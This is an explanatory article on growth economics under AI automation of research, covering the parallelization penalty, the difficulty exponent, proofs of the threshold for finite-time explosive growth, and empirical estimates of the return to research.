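# Parallelization penalties and the conditions for explosive growth

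## Growth, ideas and research done in parallel

In economics, explosive growth is growth whose rate rises so fast that output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Under steady growth, output rises by the same percentage every year. Modern growth has been close to steady. Income per person in the United States has risen by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

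Economists have lately taken explosive growth more seriously because of artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems can do what researchers and workers do, an economy can use its output to produce more labor, much as it now produces machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this possibility. In some of them growth accelerates without limit, and in others it settles at a higher steady rate. The models share most of their equations, so the outcome depends on the values of a few exponents. One of these, the parallelization penalty, measures how much less productive research becomes when many researchers work at the same time.

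### Output and capital

Most of the models begin with the same formula for the production of goods:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, chips) and L is labor. A is technology, the stock of know-how that multiplies what capital and labor make. The exponent α is between 0 and 1. A 1 percent rise in capital raises output by α percent. If markets are competitive and capital earns what it adds to output, α also equals capital's share of income, roughly a third today.

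Capital comes from saving. People save a fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year:

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

If technology and labor stay fixed and capital's exponent α is one third, doubling the capital stock doubles the amount that wears out each year but raises output, and with it new investment, by only 26 percent (2 to the power 1/3 is 1.26). As capital accumulates, replacing worn-out machines eventually takes all saving, and growth stops. In the long run, a higher saving rate only raises the level at which this happens. Output and investment keep pace with the capital stock only if α = 1, when production needs no human labor, and growth can then continue through capital accumulation alone.

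Capital amplifies growth that comes from other sources. If technology grows at rate g and the number of workers stays constant, output grows by g directly. The larger output also funds more capital, which adds α times output's own growth rate. Total output growth is therefore g/(1−α), as Aghion, Jones and Jones derive in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. With α at one third, each percentage point of technological growth yields 1.5 points of output growth.

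### Ideas need finding only once

So long-run growth needs a rising A, and A is an unusual kind of input. Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them gets in the way of another's. A truck is rival, and so is an hour of a scientist's time. Ideas are nonrival. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses the example of a computer chip: once somebody has designed it, one factory or ten factories can use the design at once, and nobody has to invent it again. (The paper copies of the blueprint are rival. The design itself is not.)

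Doubling the factories, machines and workers is therefore enough to double output, because the second factory can use the same design as the first. This is why the exponents on K and L in the formula for Y add up to one. If technology also improves, output more than doubles. Income per person also depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for capital the amount per person matters, since a million workers need a million computers but can share one spreadsheet program.

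But nonrivalry also means that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with factory production. Doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. If every input to research doubles, the second team may write the same paper as the first. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work divides into different useful pieces that people can do simultaneously and then fit back together.

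The usual way to write this down is the idea equation:

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here R is research input, the number of researchers or of AI systems doing equivalent work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is the more useful form:

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ·A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the parallelization penalty and lies between 0 and 1. Doubling research input multiplies the speed of progress by 2 to the power λ, so a lower λ means a heavier penalty. Economists also call this penalty the stepping-on-toes effect. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) describes two kinds of duplication that cause it. Duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers unaware of each other find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when firms race for one patent and only one wins.

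Take a field that suddenly has ten times as many researchers:

| λ | Speed of progress with 10 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 27 times as many |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times as many |

Even with a parallelization exponent of 0.2, enough researchers could make research go arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and models that cap how much parallel work can speed up research don't assume it.

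The difficulty exponent β (beta) describes how much harder proportional progress gets as the level of technology, A, rises. If A doubles and research input stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β, to half its previous value at β = 1 and an eighth at β = 3. The exponent reflects two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive by giving them better tools and more knowledge, but the easy discoveries are made first and the remaining ones take longer to find. At β = 1 the effects cancel, and a given team adds the same absolute amount to A each year whatever the level of A. Above 1 the second effect is stronger, so the absolute additions also shrink as A rises.

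The two exponents are easy to confuse because both make extra research less productive. λ describes the effect of many people working at the same time, while β describes the effect of applying the same effort later, to problems that earlier effort left unsolved.

### Steady growth with human researchers

What growth rate can an economy keep up if its researchers are people? For the growth rate of technology to stay constant, R^λ·A^(−β) must stay constant too, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ times the growth of research input equals β times the growth of technology:

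growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the long-run percentage rise in technology for each 1 percent rise in research input. With r at one third, a research workforce that grows by 3 percent a year supports technological growth of 1 percent a year. This growth path is stable. If technology gets ahead of the path, A^β outgrows R^λ and progress slows, and if technology falls behind, progress speeds up.

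This result goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. The growth models of the time in effect set β to zero, so the growth rate rose with the number of researchers. But the number of researchers in rich countries had risen for decades without growth accelerating. Jones set β above zero, which makes long-run growth depend on how fast research effort grows, and ultimately on how fast the population grows, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed one. If the number of researchers stops rising, technology still improves forever, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

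In the 2021 paper, Jones doubts that making researchers better can substitute for adding more of them. Twenty years of schooling makes someone a more productive researcher for life, but only by a fixed amount, and the next generation starts again from nothing. For education to produce lasting growth, a student whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and there is essentially no evidence of that. Still, by his accounting, population growth explains only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. More than 80 percent came from longer schooling, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a growing share of people in research. All of these eventually run out, so he thinks growth could slow.

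Trammell and Korinek point out that long-run data on research and technology can identify only the ratio r, not whether λ and β are both high or both low. An economy with λ = 1 and β = 3 and one with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.9 both have r = 1/3 and look identical along a steady path. If the number of researchers in each rose tenfold overnight, progress would speed up tenfold in the first but only twofold in the second. Technology in both would end up a bit more than twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but the second economy would take much longer to get there.

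### When researchers can be built

An economy can use its own output to make more machines and chips, so these are accumulable inputs, while human labor is not. AI labor, the work done by AI systems, grows with the number of chips and with better software. Once it can replace human researchers, population growth no longer limits the growth of R. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimated that worldwide research effort was growing by less than 5 percent a year and that AI cognitive labor was growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labor.

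R grows fast, but the larger change is that R now depends on A. Better technology raises output or makes software more efficient, which allows more AI researchers, who improve technology again. This loop does not exist with human researchers, at least on the time scale of modern growth, because a better chip design does not produce more people. β works against the loop, because each round leaves harder problems for the next. In the simplest version, research input rises one for one with technology, and the loop sustains itself only if r is at least 1.

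### Exponential, double-exponential and finite-time growth

A single equation is enough to show what "sustains itself" can mean. Let y be any quantity that feeds its own growth:

dy/dt = y^(1+ε)

Its growth rate is y^ε, so everything depends on the sign of ε (epsilon). If ε is zero the growth rate is constant and y grows exponentially. If ε is below zero the growth rate falls as y rises; y goes on increasing, ever more slowly in percentage terms. If ε is above zero the growth rate rises with y, and the solution is

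y = 1/(y₀^(−ε) − ε·t)^(1/ε)

where y₀ is the starting value. The bracket shrinks to zero at the date t* = 1/(ε·y₀^ε), and there y becomes infinite. The case ε = 1 with a starting value of 1 makes it easy to see how this can happen. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and infinitely many doublings fit into one unit.

When ε is above zero, the time until a growing quantity becomes infinite is 1/(ε × its initial growth rate). With initial growth of 2 percent a year, that is 50 years if ε = 1 and 500 years if ε = 0.1. An economy can therefore meet the condition for explosive growth and still accelerate very little for generations.

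Double-exponential growth lies between exponential and finite-time growth. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, which happens, for instance, when machines do all the work and technology improves at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek describe robots whose number doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Doubling times still shrink, but only roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so output is finite on every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion and the finite-time kind Type II, while Trammell and Korinek call the finite-time kind hyperbolic. From here on, "explosive" refers only to finite-time growth.

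The value ε = 0 is a knife-edge condition, the exact combination of parameters that separates explosive growth from steady growth. In a growth model, ε depends on parameters such as λ, β and α, and in the simplest loop above it equals λ − β. There is no reason why these exponents should cancel exactly, so an economy will nearly always be on one side or the other. Below the edge, the loop cannot sustain growth by itself, so growth settles at a steady rate if the population keeps rising and fades if it does not. On the edge, growth is exponential if the population is fixed and double-exponential if it is rising. Jones argued in 2021 that human population growth does not depend on such an exact cancellation, because cells and people reproduce in proportion to their number.

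No economy will ever produce an infinite amount of anything. If output becomes infinite at some date in one of these models, the model will have stopped applying by then, because some input it leaves out will have begun to limit output. Aghion and colleagues mention the laws of physics, noting that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics caps the efficiency of power plants.

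### Notation

Papers in this field use the same few Greek letters for different things. The easiest to misread is β, which in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues is the share of tasks that have been automated.

| Symbol | Meaning from here on | What else to expect in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| α | exponent on capital in goods production | in Aghion and colleagues, also the importance of automated tasks in goods production |
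| λ | exponent on research input (parallelization penalty) | Jones, in 2004, also uses it as a plain scale factor |
| β | difficulty exponent | many papers write φ instead, with β = 1 − φ |
| r | return to research, λ/β | an interest rate in Jones and Williams |
| A | technology, entering output with exponent 1 | Jones often writes A^σ, which multiplies the growth that ideas bring by σ |

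## AI does the research while people make the goods

Aghion and colleagues showed that growth can explode if AI takes over research while factories, farms and hospitals still need people, even if people also do some of the research. Whether growth explodes depends on one combination of the model's exponents.

The equation for y above had a single quantity feeding its own growth. Here there are two quantities, capital and technology, and each feeds the other:

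Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ·A^(−β), with R = K^f·L^(1−f)

Only the formula for research input R is new. It treats research as a long list of tasks, an approach that Aghion and colleagues take from the economist Joseph Zeira. Capital (chips, servers, laboratory machines) does the automated tasks, and people do the rest. The exponent f is the share of research tasks that are automated. At f = 1, research uses only capital. At f = 0.5, doubling the capital raises research input by 41 percent, and doubling the number of human researchers as well raises it by another 41 percent.

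For now, the number of people is constant and a fixed share of the capital stock goes to research. These constants affect how fast the economy grows but not the threshold, so the formulas leave them out.

### One round of the loop

If capital is permanently 1 percent higher than it would have been, research input is f percent higher and, after the parallelization penalty, research runs λf percent faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) integrates the idea equation and finds that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research net of duplication. A^β therefore ends up λf percent larger, and the level of technology, A, ends up λf/β percent larger, or f·r percent.

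In the other direction, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises both output and capital by 1/(1−α) percent, because capital amplifies technological growth, as described earlier. If α is 0.4, capital ends up 1.67 percent higher.

Multiplying the two effects gives the loop gain:

G = f·λ / (β·(1−α)) = f·r/(1−α)

Growth explodes if G is greater than 1, which is the same as saying that λf is greater than β·(1−α).

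With α = 0.4, β = 1, f = 1 and λ = 0.7, G is 1.17. A 1 percent improvement in technology then leads, through capital and research, to further improvements of 1.17, 1.36 and 1.59 percent in successive rounds. With λ at 0.5, G is 0.83 and the improvements shrink to 0.83, 0.69 and 0.58 percent, so the loop dies out unless something outside it keeps improving technology.

Trammell and Korinek reach the same threshold in two lines. If capital stays proportional to output, then K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the idea equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(λf/(1−α) − β), so growth speeds up as technology improves if the exponent is positive. They offer this as intuition and leave the proof to another paper. The argument does need a separate proof, because capital does not stay proportional to output near an explosion, as the solution below shows.

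The model has one kind of capital and one technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition for several research sectors that improve one another. That condition comes up again once software and chips have their own equations.

### How heavy a penalty the loop can bear

Solving the threshold for λ gives the critical value, the heaviest penalty at which growth can still explode:

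critical λ = β·(1−α)/f

At α = 0.4, β = 1 and f = 1, the critical value of λ is 0.6, so growth is explosive at λ = 0.7 but not at λ = 0.5. If AI does only half of the research tasks, the critical value rises to 1.2. Since λ cannot exceed 1, growth is then never explosive at those values of α and β.

| Capital's exponent in goods production, α | β = 1, f = 1 | β = 1, f = 0.75 | β = 1, f = 0.5 | β = 3, f = 1 |
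|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The table gives the critical λ for each combination. Growth explodes only if the actual λ is higher, so it cannot explode where the entry is 1 or more.

As α rises down the table, explosive growth remains possible under a heavier parallelization penalty. Although α describes how people and machines make goods, it affects research because better technology has to turn into more capital before it can turn into more research. When α is high, the capital bought with extra output produces much of the next round of output, so each improvement in technology leads to a larger capital stock. At α = 0.8, a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to 5 percent more capital, compared with 1.5 percent when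 α is one third. Automating goods production therefore helps to set off a research explosion even if λ and β never change.

Trammell and Korinek treat the top row, where α is 0, as the approximate long-run case if machines cannot really substitute for people in goods production. Output then rises only as fast as technology times the number of workers, however many machines there are. For fully automated research, the threshold is the same as for the simplest loop in the previous section.

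λ and β enter the threshold only as the ratio r, so two economies with the same r are on the same side of it whether their penalty is light or heavy. If r were one third, fully automated research would need α above two thirds. What researchers have actually measured is the subject of the next section.

The columns with f below 1 depend on the assumption that enough capital can make up for any shortage of people. In K^f·L^(1−f) with f = 0.5, a hundred times the capital with the same number of people gives ten times the research input. This form, called Cobb-Douglas, sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to exactly 1.

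Aghion and colleagues also consider lower and higher elasticities. Suppose half of the tasks are automated, the elasticity is 0.5, and research starts with equal amounts of capital and labor. In their formula, a hundred times the capital then almost doubles research input, and even unlimited capital only doubles it. The tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, so growth doesn't explode at any value of λ until machines can do all of them. If the elasticity is above 1, people are not a necessary input. Capital accumulation alone then brings explosive growth under fairly general conditions, with no further automation, and Aghion and colleagues treat this as a reason to think the elasticity in research is below 1. The partial-automation columns are therefore the least secure part of the table, while the f = 1 columns do not depend on the elasticity in research.

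### Proof of the threshold

The loop argument shows that each round is larger than the one before. Double-exponential growth is consistent with that, so a proof has to show that the growth rate rises fast enough.

The shortest proof is in Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. It replaces K and A with two new variables that are easier to handle:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β

The variable a is the one that grows with cumulative research. If research input is constant, a rises by the same amount every year, whatever the value of β. The variable k does the same job for capital: with technology fixed and no depreciation, it also rises by the same amount every year. Each substitution removes the diminishing returns from one equation. Differentiating them, and leaving depreciation aside for the moment, gives

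dk/dt = (1−α)·K^(−α)·dK/dt = c₁·A = c₁·a^n, with n = 1/β

da/dt = β·A^(β−1)·dA/dt = c₂·K^(λf) = c₂·k^m, with m = λf/(1−α)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that collect the saving rate and the number of people. The exponent n is the strength of the link from technology to capital, and m is the strength of the link back. Their product is λf/(β(1−α)), which is G.

Next, find how k and a move together. Dividing the capital equation by the technology equation removes time:

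dk/da = c₁·a^n / (c₂·k^m)

Collect the k terms on one side and the a terms on the other, and integrate:

c₂·k^(m+1)/(m+1) = c₁·a^(n+1)/(n+1) + constant

(Jones's note differentiates the technology equation a second time instead and arrives at the same relation.) As a grows, the constant stops mattering, and k becomes proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). Putting this back into the technology equation leaves a single equation in a:

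da/dt ≈ C·a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

The time a takes to reach infinity is the sum, from its starting value upward, of the time da/(C·a^η) it takes to cover each small distance da. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), which is that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) converges. In two of its examples close to the border, f(A) = A·log A gives double-exponential growth with A finite on every date, while f(A) = A·(log A)² makes A infinite at a finite date.

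The integral converges for a^η only if η is greater than 1. That requires m(n+1) > m+1, and subtracting m from both sides leaves mn > 1, or G > 1. Technology then reaches infinity at a finite date, and so does capital, because it rises along with a.

The note leaves out the one-line proof of the converse. If G is 1 or less, then η is also 1 or less, so the integral is infinite and a is finite on every date.

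### A check, and how long it takes

Another way to find the threshold is to assume an explosion and see whether the equations allow one. Let T be the date of the explosion, and try

K proportional to (T−t)^(−p) and A proportional to (T−t)^(−q)

If p and q are positive, both quantities become infinite at T. Their growth rates, p/(T−t) and q/(T−t), rise as t approaches T.

In the capital equation, dK/dt has the exponent −p−1, and A·K^α has the exponent −q−αp. They must match, so q = 1 + (1−α)p. In the technology equation, the growth rate on the left has the exponent −1, and K^(λf)·A^(−β) on the right has the exponent −λfp + βq. These must match too, so λfp = 1 + βq. Combining the two conditions gives

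p = (1+β) / (λf − β(1−α))

The numerator is always positive, and the denominator is positive only if λf > β(1−α), which is again the condition G > 1. Below the threshold, p is negative, so capital would have to shrink to nothing as time approaches T, which contradicts the assumption. As the economy approaches the threshold from above, p goes to infinity.

The exponent p also determines how sudden the explosion is. At α = 0.4, β = 1, f = 1 and λ = 0.7, p is 20 and q is 13. Output is then proportional to (T−t)^(−21), so it grows at the rate 21/(T−t). An economy on this path that grows by 3 percent a year is 700 years from its explosion, and one that grows by 30 percent is 70 years away. With no parallelization penalty (λ = 1), p is 5 and economies growing at those rates are 200 and 20 years away.

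These dates are rough because they ignore depreciation and assume that the economy has already settled on the path. Replacing human researchers with a large stock of chips could also raise growth sharply at the start, which would bring the date closer in the same proportion. Still, an economy slightly above the threshold can take a very long time to behave differently from one slightly below it.

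Here r determines whether growth explodes, but the penalty also affects when. With α = 0.4 and f = 1 again, an economy where λ and β are both 1 has the same r and the same loop gain of 1.67 as one where both are 0.3. At 3 percent growth, the explosion is 200 years away in the first economy and about 390 years away in the second.

The two-line argument goes wrong by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. In the full solution, output has the exponent 21 and capital has 20, so the ratio of capital to output falls toward zero as time approaches T. Output grows too fast for investment to keep capital in proportion. At λ = 0.7, the growth rate of technology rises with A^(1/13) in the full solution, but with A^(1/6) in the two-line argument. The two-line argument still gives the right threshold, because capital does stay proportional to output exactly at the threshold, where growth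 rates are constant.

### Depreciation

The proof so far ignored depreciation, which, in terms of k, adds the term −(1−α)δ·k to the capital equation. Jones's note argues that this term cannot stop the explosion, because the investment term c₁·a^n becomes much larger than it once a is large enough. The note only sketches this step, but the relation between k and a supports it. The ratio of a^n to k rises in proportion to a^((G−1)/(m+1)), which grows without limit when G is above 1.

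Growth rates give a more direct way to see it. Write g_A for the growth rate of technology and g_K for that of capital. Since g_A is proportional to K^(λf)·A^(−β), it changes at the percentage rate

λf·g_K − β·g_A

Capital's growth rate plus depreciation, g_K + δ, equals s·Y/K, and this sum changes at the percentage rate

g_A − (1−α)·g_K

So technology accelerates when g_K > (β/λf)·g_A, and capital accelerates when g_K < g_A/(1−α). Both can accelerate at once only if β/λf < 1/(1−α), which is again the condition G > 1. Neither limit depends on δ.

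At λ = 0.7 in the running example, the growth rates of capital and technology both rise when capital grows between 1.43 and 1.67 times as fast as technology. An economy that enters this range stays in it, because at the upper limit only technology's growth rate rises, which lowers the ratio, and at the lower limit only capital's does, which raises it. Depreciation delays the explosion because capital accumulates more slowly from the same starting stocks. An economy that starts with more capital than its saving can maintain loses some at first, but its technology keeps improving.

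Below the threshold, depreciation doesn't change the conclusion either. Capital and technology stay finite without depreciation, and depreciation can only lower them.

### Exactly on the edge

If G equals 1 and the population is fixed, growth settles at a constant rate. That rate is permanently higher in a country that saves more or has more people, although neither has a lasting effect on growth in the standard model.

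Population growth therefore has a large effect on the edge. In the simplest case, Trammell and Korinek's version with α = 0 and f = 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β)·L^λ. On the edge λ equals β, so the term in A disappears and the growth rate is proportional to L^λ. If the population rises by 1 percent a year and λ is 0.6, the growth rate itself rises by 0.6 percent a year, which makes growth double-exponential. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would grow by 4 percent a year about 116 years later, and by 8 percent after another 116.

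Above the edge, growth explodes with or without more people, as Aghion and colleagues note.

### The chapter's notation and the history of the proof

A reader who opens the chapter by Aghion and colleagues will find the threshold in different letters:

| Here | In the chapter |
|---|---|
| G | γ |
| λf, capital's exponent in research | β |
| λ(1−f), the exponent on human researchers | λ |
| β, the difficulty exponent | 1 − φ |
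| exponent of 1 on technology in goods production | σ |

Their condition is γ = σ/(1−α) · β/(1−φ) > 1. Setting σ to 1 doesn't lose generality, because treating A^σ as the level of technology gives the same model with a difficulty exponent of (1−φ)/σ.

Their example sets α, β and φ all to one half, so γ is 2σ and growth explodes if σ is above one half. With σ = 1, this corresponds in the notation used here to α = 0.5, λf = 0.5 and a difficulty exponent of 0.5, which gives a loop gain G of 2. The example shows that growth can explode without full automation of either goods or research, but it relies on a low difficulty exponent. With an exponent of 1, the same economy would be exactly at the threshold for explosive growth, and with an exponent of 3 its loop gain would be one third.

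Aghion and colleagues describe their β as the fraction of research tasks that machines do, which does not account for a parallelization penalty. But their condition already covers the penalty if β is read as the exponent on capital. An economy with fully automated research and λ = 0.5 has the same exponent on capital as one with half of its research automated and no penalty, so both reach the threshold at the same α.

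The chapter's condition is correct, but its proof contains a mistake. The proof multiplies the two growth rates together and uses a chain of inequalities to conclude that the growth rate of technology rises at least as fast as A^((γ−1)/2). Philip Trammell found the mistake, and Jones has since marked the last step as wrong in the copy on his website. The inequality also overstates how quickly growth accelerates. With α = 0.3, a difficulty exponent of 0.5 and λf = 0.9, it implies that the growth rate rises with at least the 0.79 power of technology, but the correct power is 0.34. Growth still explodes in this case, but more gradually than the inequality implies.

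Trammell supplied a correct proof. He also reviewed the whole chapter for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, and rated it 92 out of 100 (Trammell 2023, *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*). While writing the review, he found five errors beyond the five that one of the economists had already corrected online. He thought that none of them overturned a central conclusion, but that they made it harder to trust any result a reader had not checked. Aghion and colleagues replied that they agreed with all of his points.

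Jones was glad to see that Trammell's proof was not trivial, but he suspected that a cleaner one existed and kept the problem as a test for AI models. On 13 December 2025 he pasted the set-up into OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked for the key condition, a formal argument and an intuition. He had already stated in the prompt that the singularity occurs when γ is above 1, but the model found the substitutions k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β and the short argument that follows from them. Jones published the answer on 2 January 2026, listing the author as ChatGPT "via" himself, and wrote that he wished he had come up with it in 2017.

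## What has been measured: the penalty and the return to research

In the condition G > 1, λ and β appear only as their ratio r, the return to research. Economists have estimated λ by itself, often from patents, and r from decades of data on productivity and research spending. Published estimates of λ average about 0.2, which is a heavy penalty. Using that number in a growth model with a β from the long-run data counts the penalty twice, and the error is big enough to change a forecast.

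### Estimates of λ by itself

A typical study compares countries, regions or firms over a number of years. In logarithms the idea equation is a straight line:

log(dA/dt) = λ·log R + (1−β)·log A

A regression of the number of new patents on research input and the existing stock of patents estimates λ as the coefficient on research input. If a country with 10 percent more research input produces 2 percent more new patents from the same stock, λ is about 0.2.

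Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates in a meta-regression, which relates the size of each estimate to features of its study, such as how the study measured research and which countries it covered. The average estimate was around 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals prefer statistically significant results and usually inflates the average in a literature that looks for a positive effect.

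The estimates vary a lot with the method. They are higher in studies that measure research by labor or allow for international linkages, and lower in studies that measure research by population or cover only rich countries. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give a reason to expect lower values from spending data. Where a lot of money already goes into research, part of a doubled budget goes to higher pay for researchers, so real research input less than doubles. The regression attributes the shortfall to λ, which lowers the estimate.

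Estimates from instrumental variables, which use only the variation in research input that comes from an outside cause, are higher too, which suggests that the 0.2 may be too low. Errors in measuring research pull the slope of an ordinary regression toward zero (if half of the measured variation is error, the slope is half its true size), and good instruments remove that bias. If the main problem were that firms hire researchers when good ideas are already in sight, ordinary regressions would overstate λ and instruments would lower it.

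A change in the law can multiply patents without any change in research or technology. Some studies use patent counts to measure research input, and Erdil and colleagues warn that the estimated λ can then be very low, because measured input rises with no effect on technology. Legal changes also make patent counts unreliable as a measure of output.

Most growth theorists have worked with a lighter penalty. In a calibrated model, Jones and Williams found that firms typically do too little research. The cases where firms do too much require strong duplication, but λ is still above 0.2 in one of them. In the working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set λ to 1 and used 3/4 as a check. They saw no consensus on the right value, and noted that one economist had considered a λ above 1 on the grounds that researchers help each other.

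They also expected λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. Doubling research within a year would cause a lot of duplication and draw in less talented people, but the same increase spread over decades might have much smaller effects of both kinds. If so, a regression on yearly data would measure the short-run value.

### Why long-run data reveal only the ratio

Trammell and Korinek point out that long-run data identify only r. The same limit applies to any regression on two smooth trends, because only departures from the steady path help identify λ.

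The time a departure from steady growth takes to fade depends on λ. The growth rate of technology changes at the percentage rate λ·g_R − β·g_A, where g_R and g_A are the growth rates of research input and technology. Near the steady path, the gap between the actual growth rate and its long-run level closes at the rate β·g_A, which equals λ·g_R. If research input grows by 4.3 percent a year, half of the gap closes in about 16 years when λ is 1 and in about 80 years when λ is 0.2. A clean record of one such transition would in principle be enough to determine λ, but productivity growth is noisy, and Erdil and colleagues often could not reject even λ = 0, which would mean that research input has no effect on progress.

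The ratio r is much easier to measure. It can be calculated by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research input, without knowing λ.

### The return to research in the whole economy and in chips

Bloom and colleagues made this calculation for the United States. They measured technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that capital and labor do not account for. To measure research input, they divided investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films.

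The effective number of researchers rose 23-fold from the 1930s on, or 4.3 percent a year. Research productivity, which is TFP growth per researcher, fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. With λ set to 1, the idea equation makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of technology. TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year, which gives a β of 3.4. In the published version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), β for the whole economy is 3.1, so r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

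For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This is growth of 35 percent a year, and sustaining it took an 18-fold increase in research effort between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 5, and β is the inverse, 0.2. The productivity of chip research has fallen quickly because the industry has expanded research so quickly, not because chip research is running out of ideas faster than other fields.

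| Field (working paper of 2017) | β if λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 (3.1 as published) | 0.29 (0.32) |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Listed firms, sales over three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting the relevant research. For cotton, research productivity fell by 3.4 percent a year on one count and rose by 1.3 percent a year on the other. The chip figure also depends on whose research counts. Counting each firm's spending in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents gives research growth of 4.8 percent a year and an r of about 7. Counting only Intel's gives growth of 13.6 percent a year and an r of 2.6, but Intel was tiny in 1971, so its research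 grew from a small base.

Bloom and colleagues tried many more fields than they reported. They wanted to include the price of light, but could not put together a single series for all the research on the generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that lowered it. The economy-wide figure avoids that problem, but nobody observes TFP directly. Erdil and colleagues note that if some of the measured growth came from putting workers and capital to better use, ideas grew more slowly than TFP and r is lower.

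An r of 5 for chips is compatible with an r of 0.32 for the economy because the two use different measures of technology, and a chip with 1 percent more transistors doesn't raise output by 1 percent. In the previous section's loop, A multiplies all output, so the economy-wide r applies. With fully automated research and α = 0.4, it gives a loop gain of 0.54, so growth doesn't explode. Chips need their own equations, and so does AI software, for which the estimates of r are different again.

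### Counting the penalty twice

The β of 3.1 fits American history if λ is 1. If λ is 0.2, β must be about 0.62 to fit the same history, because the ratio λ/β has to stay at 0.32. When extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, they add little effective research, so a mild increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas is enough to explain why growth did not speed up.

Keeping β at 3.1 while lowering λ to 0.2, based on the meta-analysis, is a mistake. It gives r = 0.2/3.1, or 0.06, a fifth of the measured value. For each combination of λ and β, the table shows the predicted technology growth when research input grows by 4.3 percent a year, the observed rate, and the loop gain when α = 0.4 and research is fully automated.

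| λ | β | r | Predicted growth of technology | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 1.4% a year | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 1.4% a year | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 1.4% a year | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.3% a year | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 6.9% a year | 2.7 |

The fourth row counts the penalty twice. If it were right, a 23-fold increase in research would have raised technology by about 22 percent in the long run, whereas TFP roughly tripled. The fifth row makes the opposite mistake. It omits the penalty but uses a β that belongs with a heavy one, which makes an economy well below the threshold appear far above it. The same mix-up with chips, pairing λ = 0.2 with β = 0.2, would predict that transistor counts grow by 7 percent a year.

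The patent literature does not support the fourth row either. According to Erdil and colleagues, Neves and Sequeira's 2018 companion meta-analysis found that returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly, which means β is not far above zero. So estimates of the same general kind pair a low λ with a low β. The ratio of λ to β in these studies still can't replace r for the economy, because A in many of them is a stock of patents, and TFP need not grow at the same rate as that stock.

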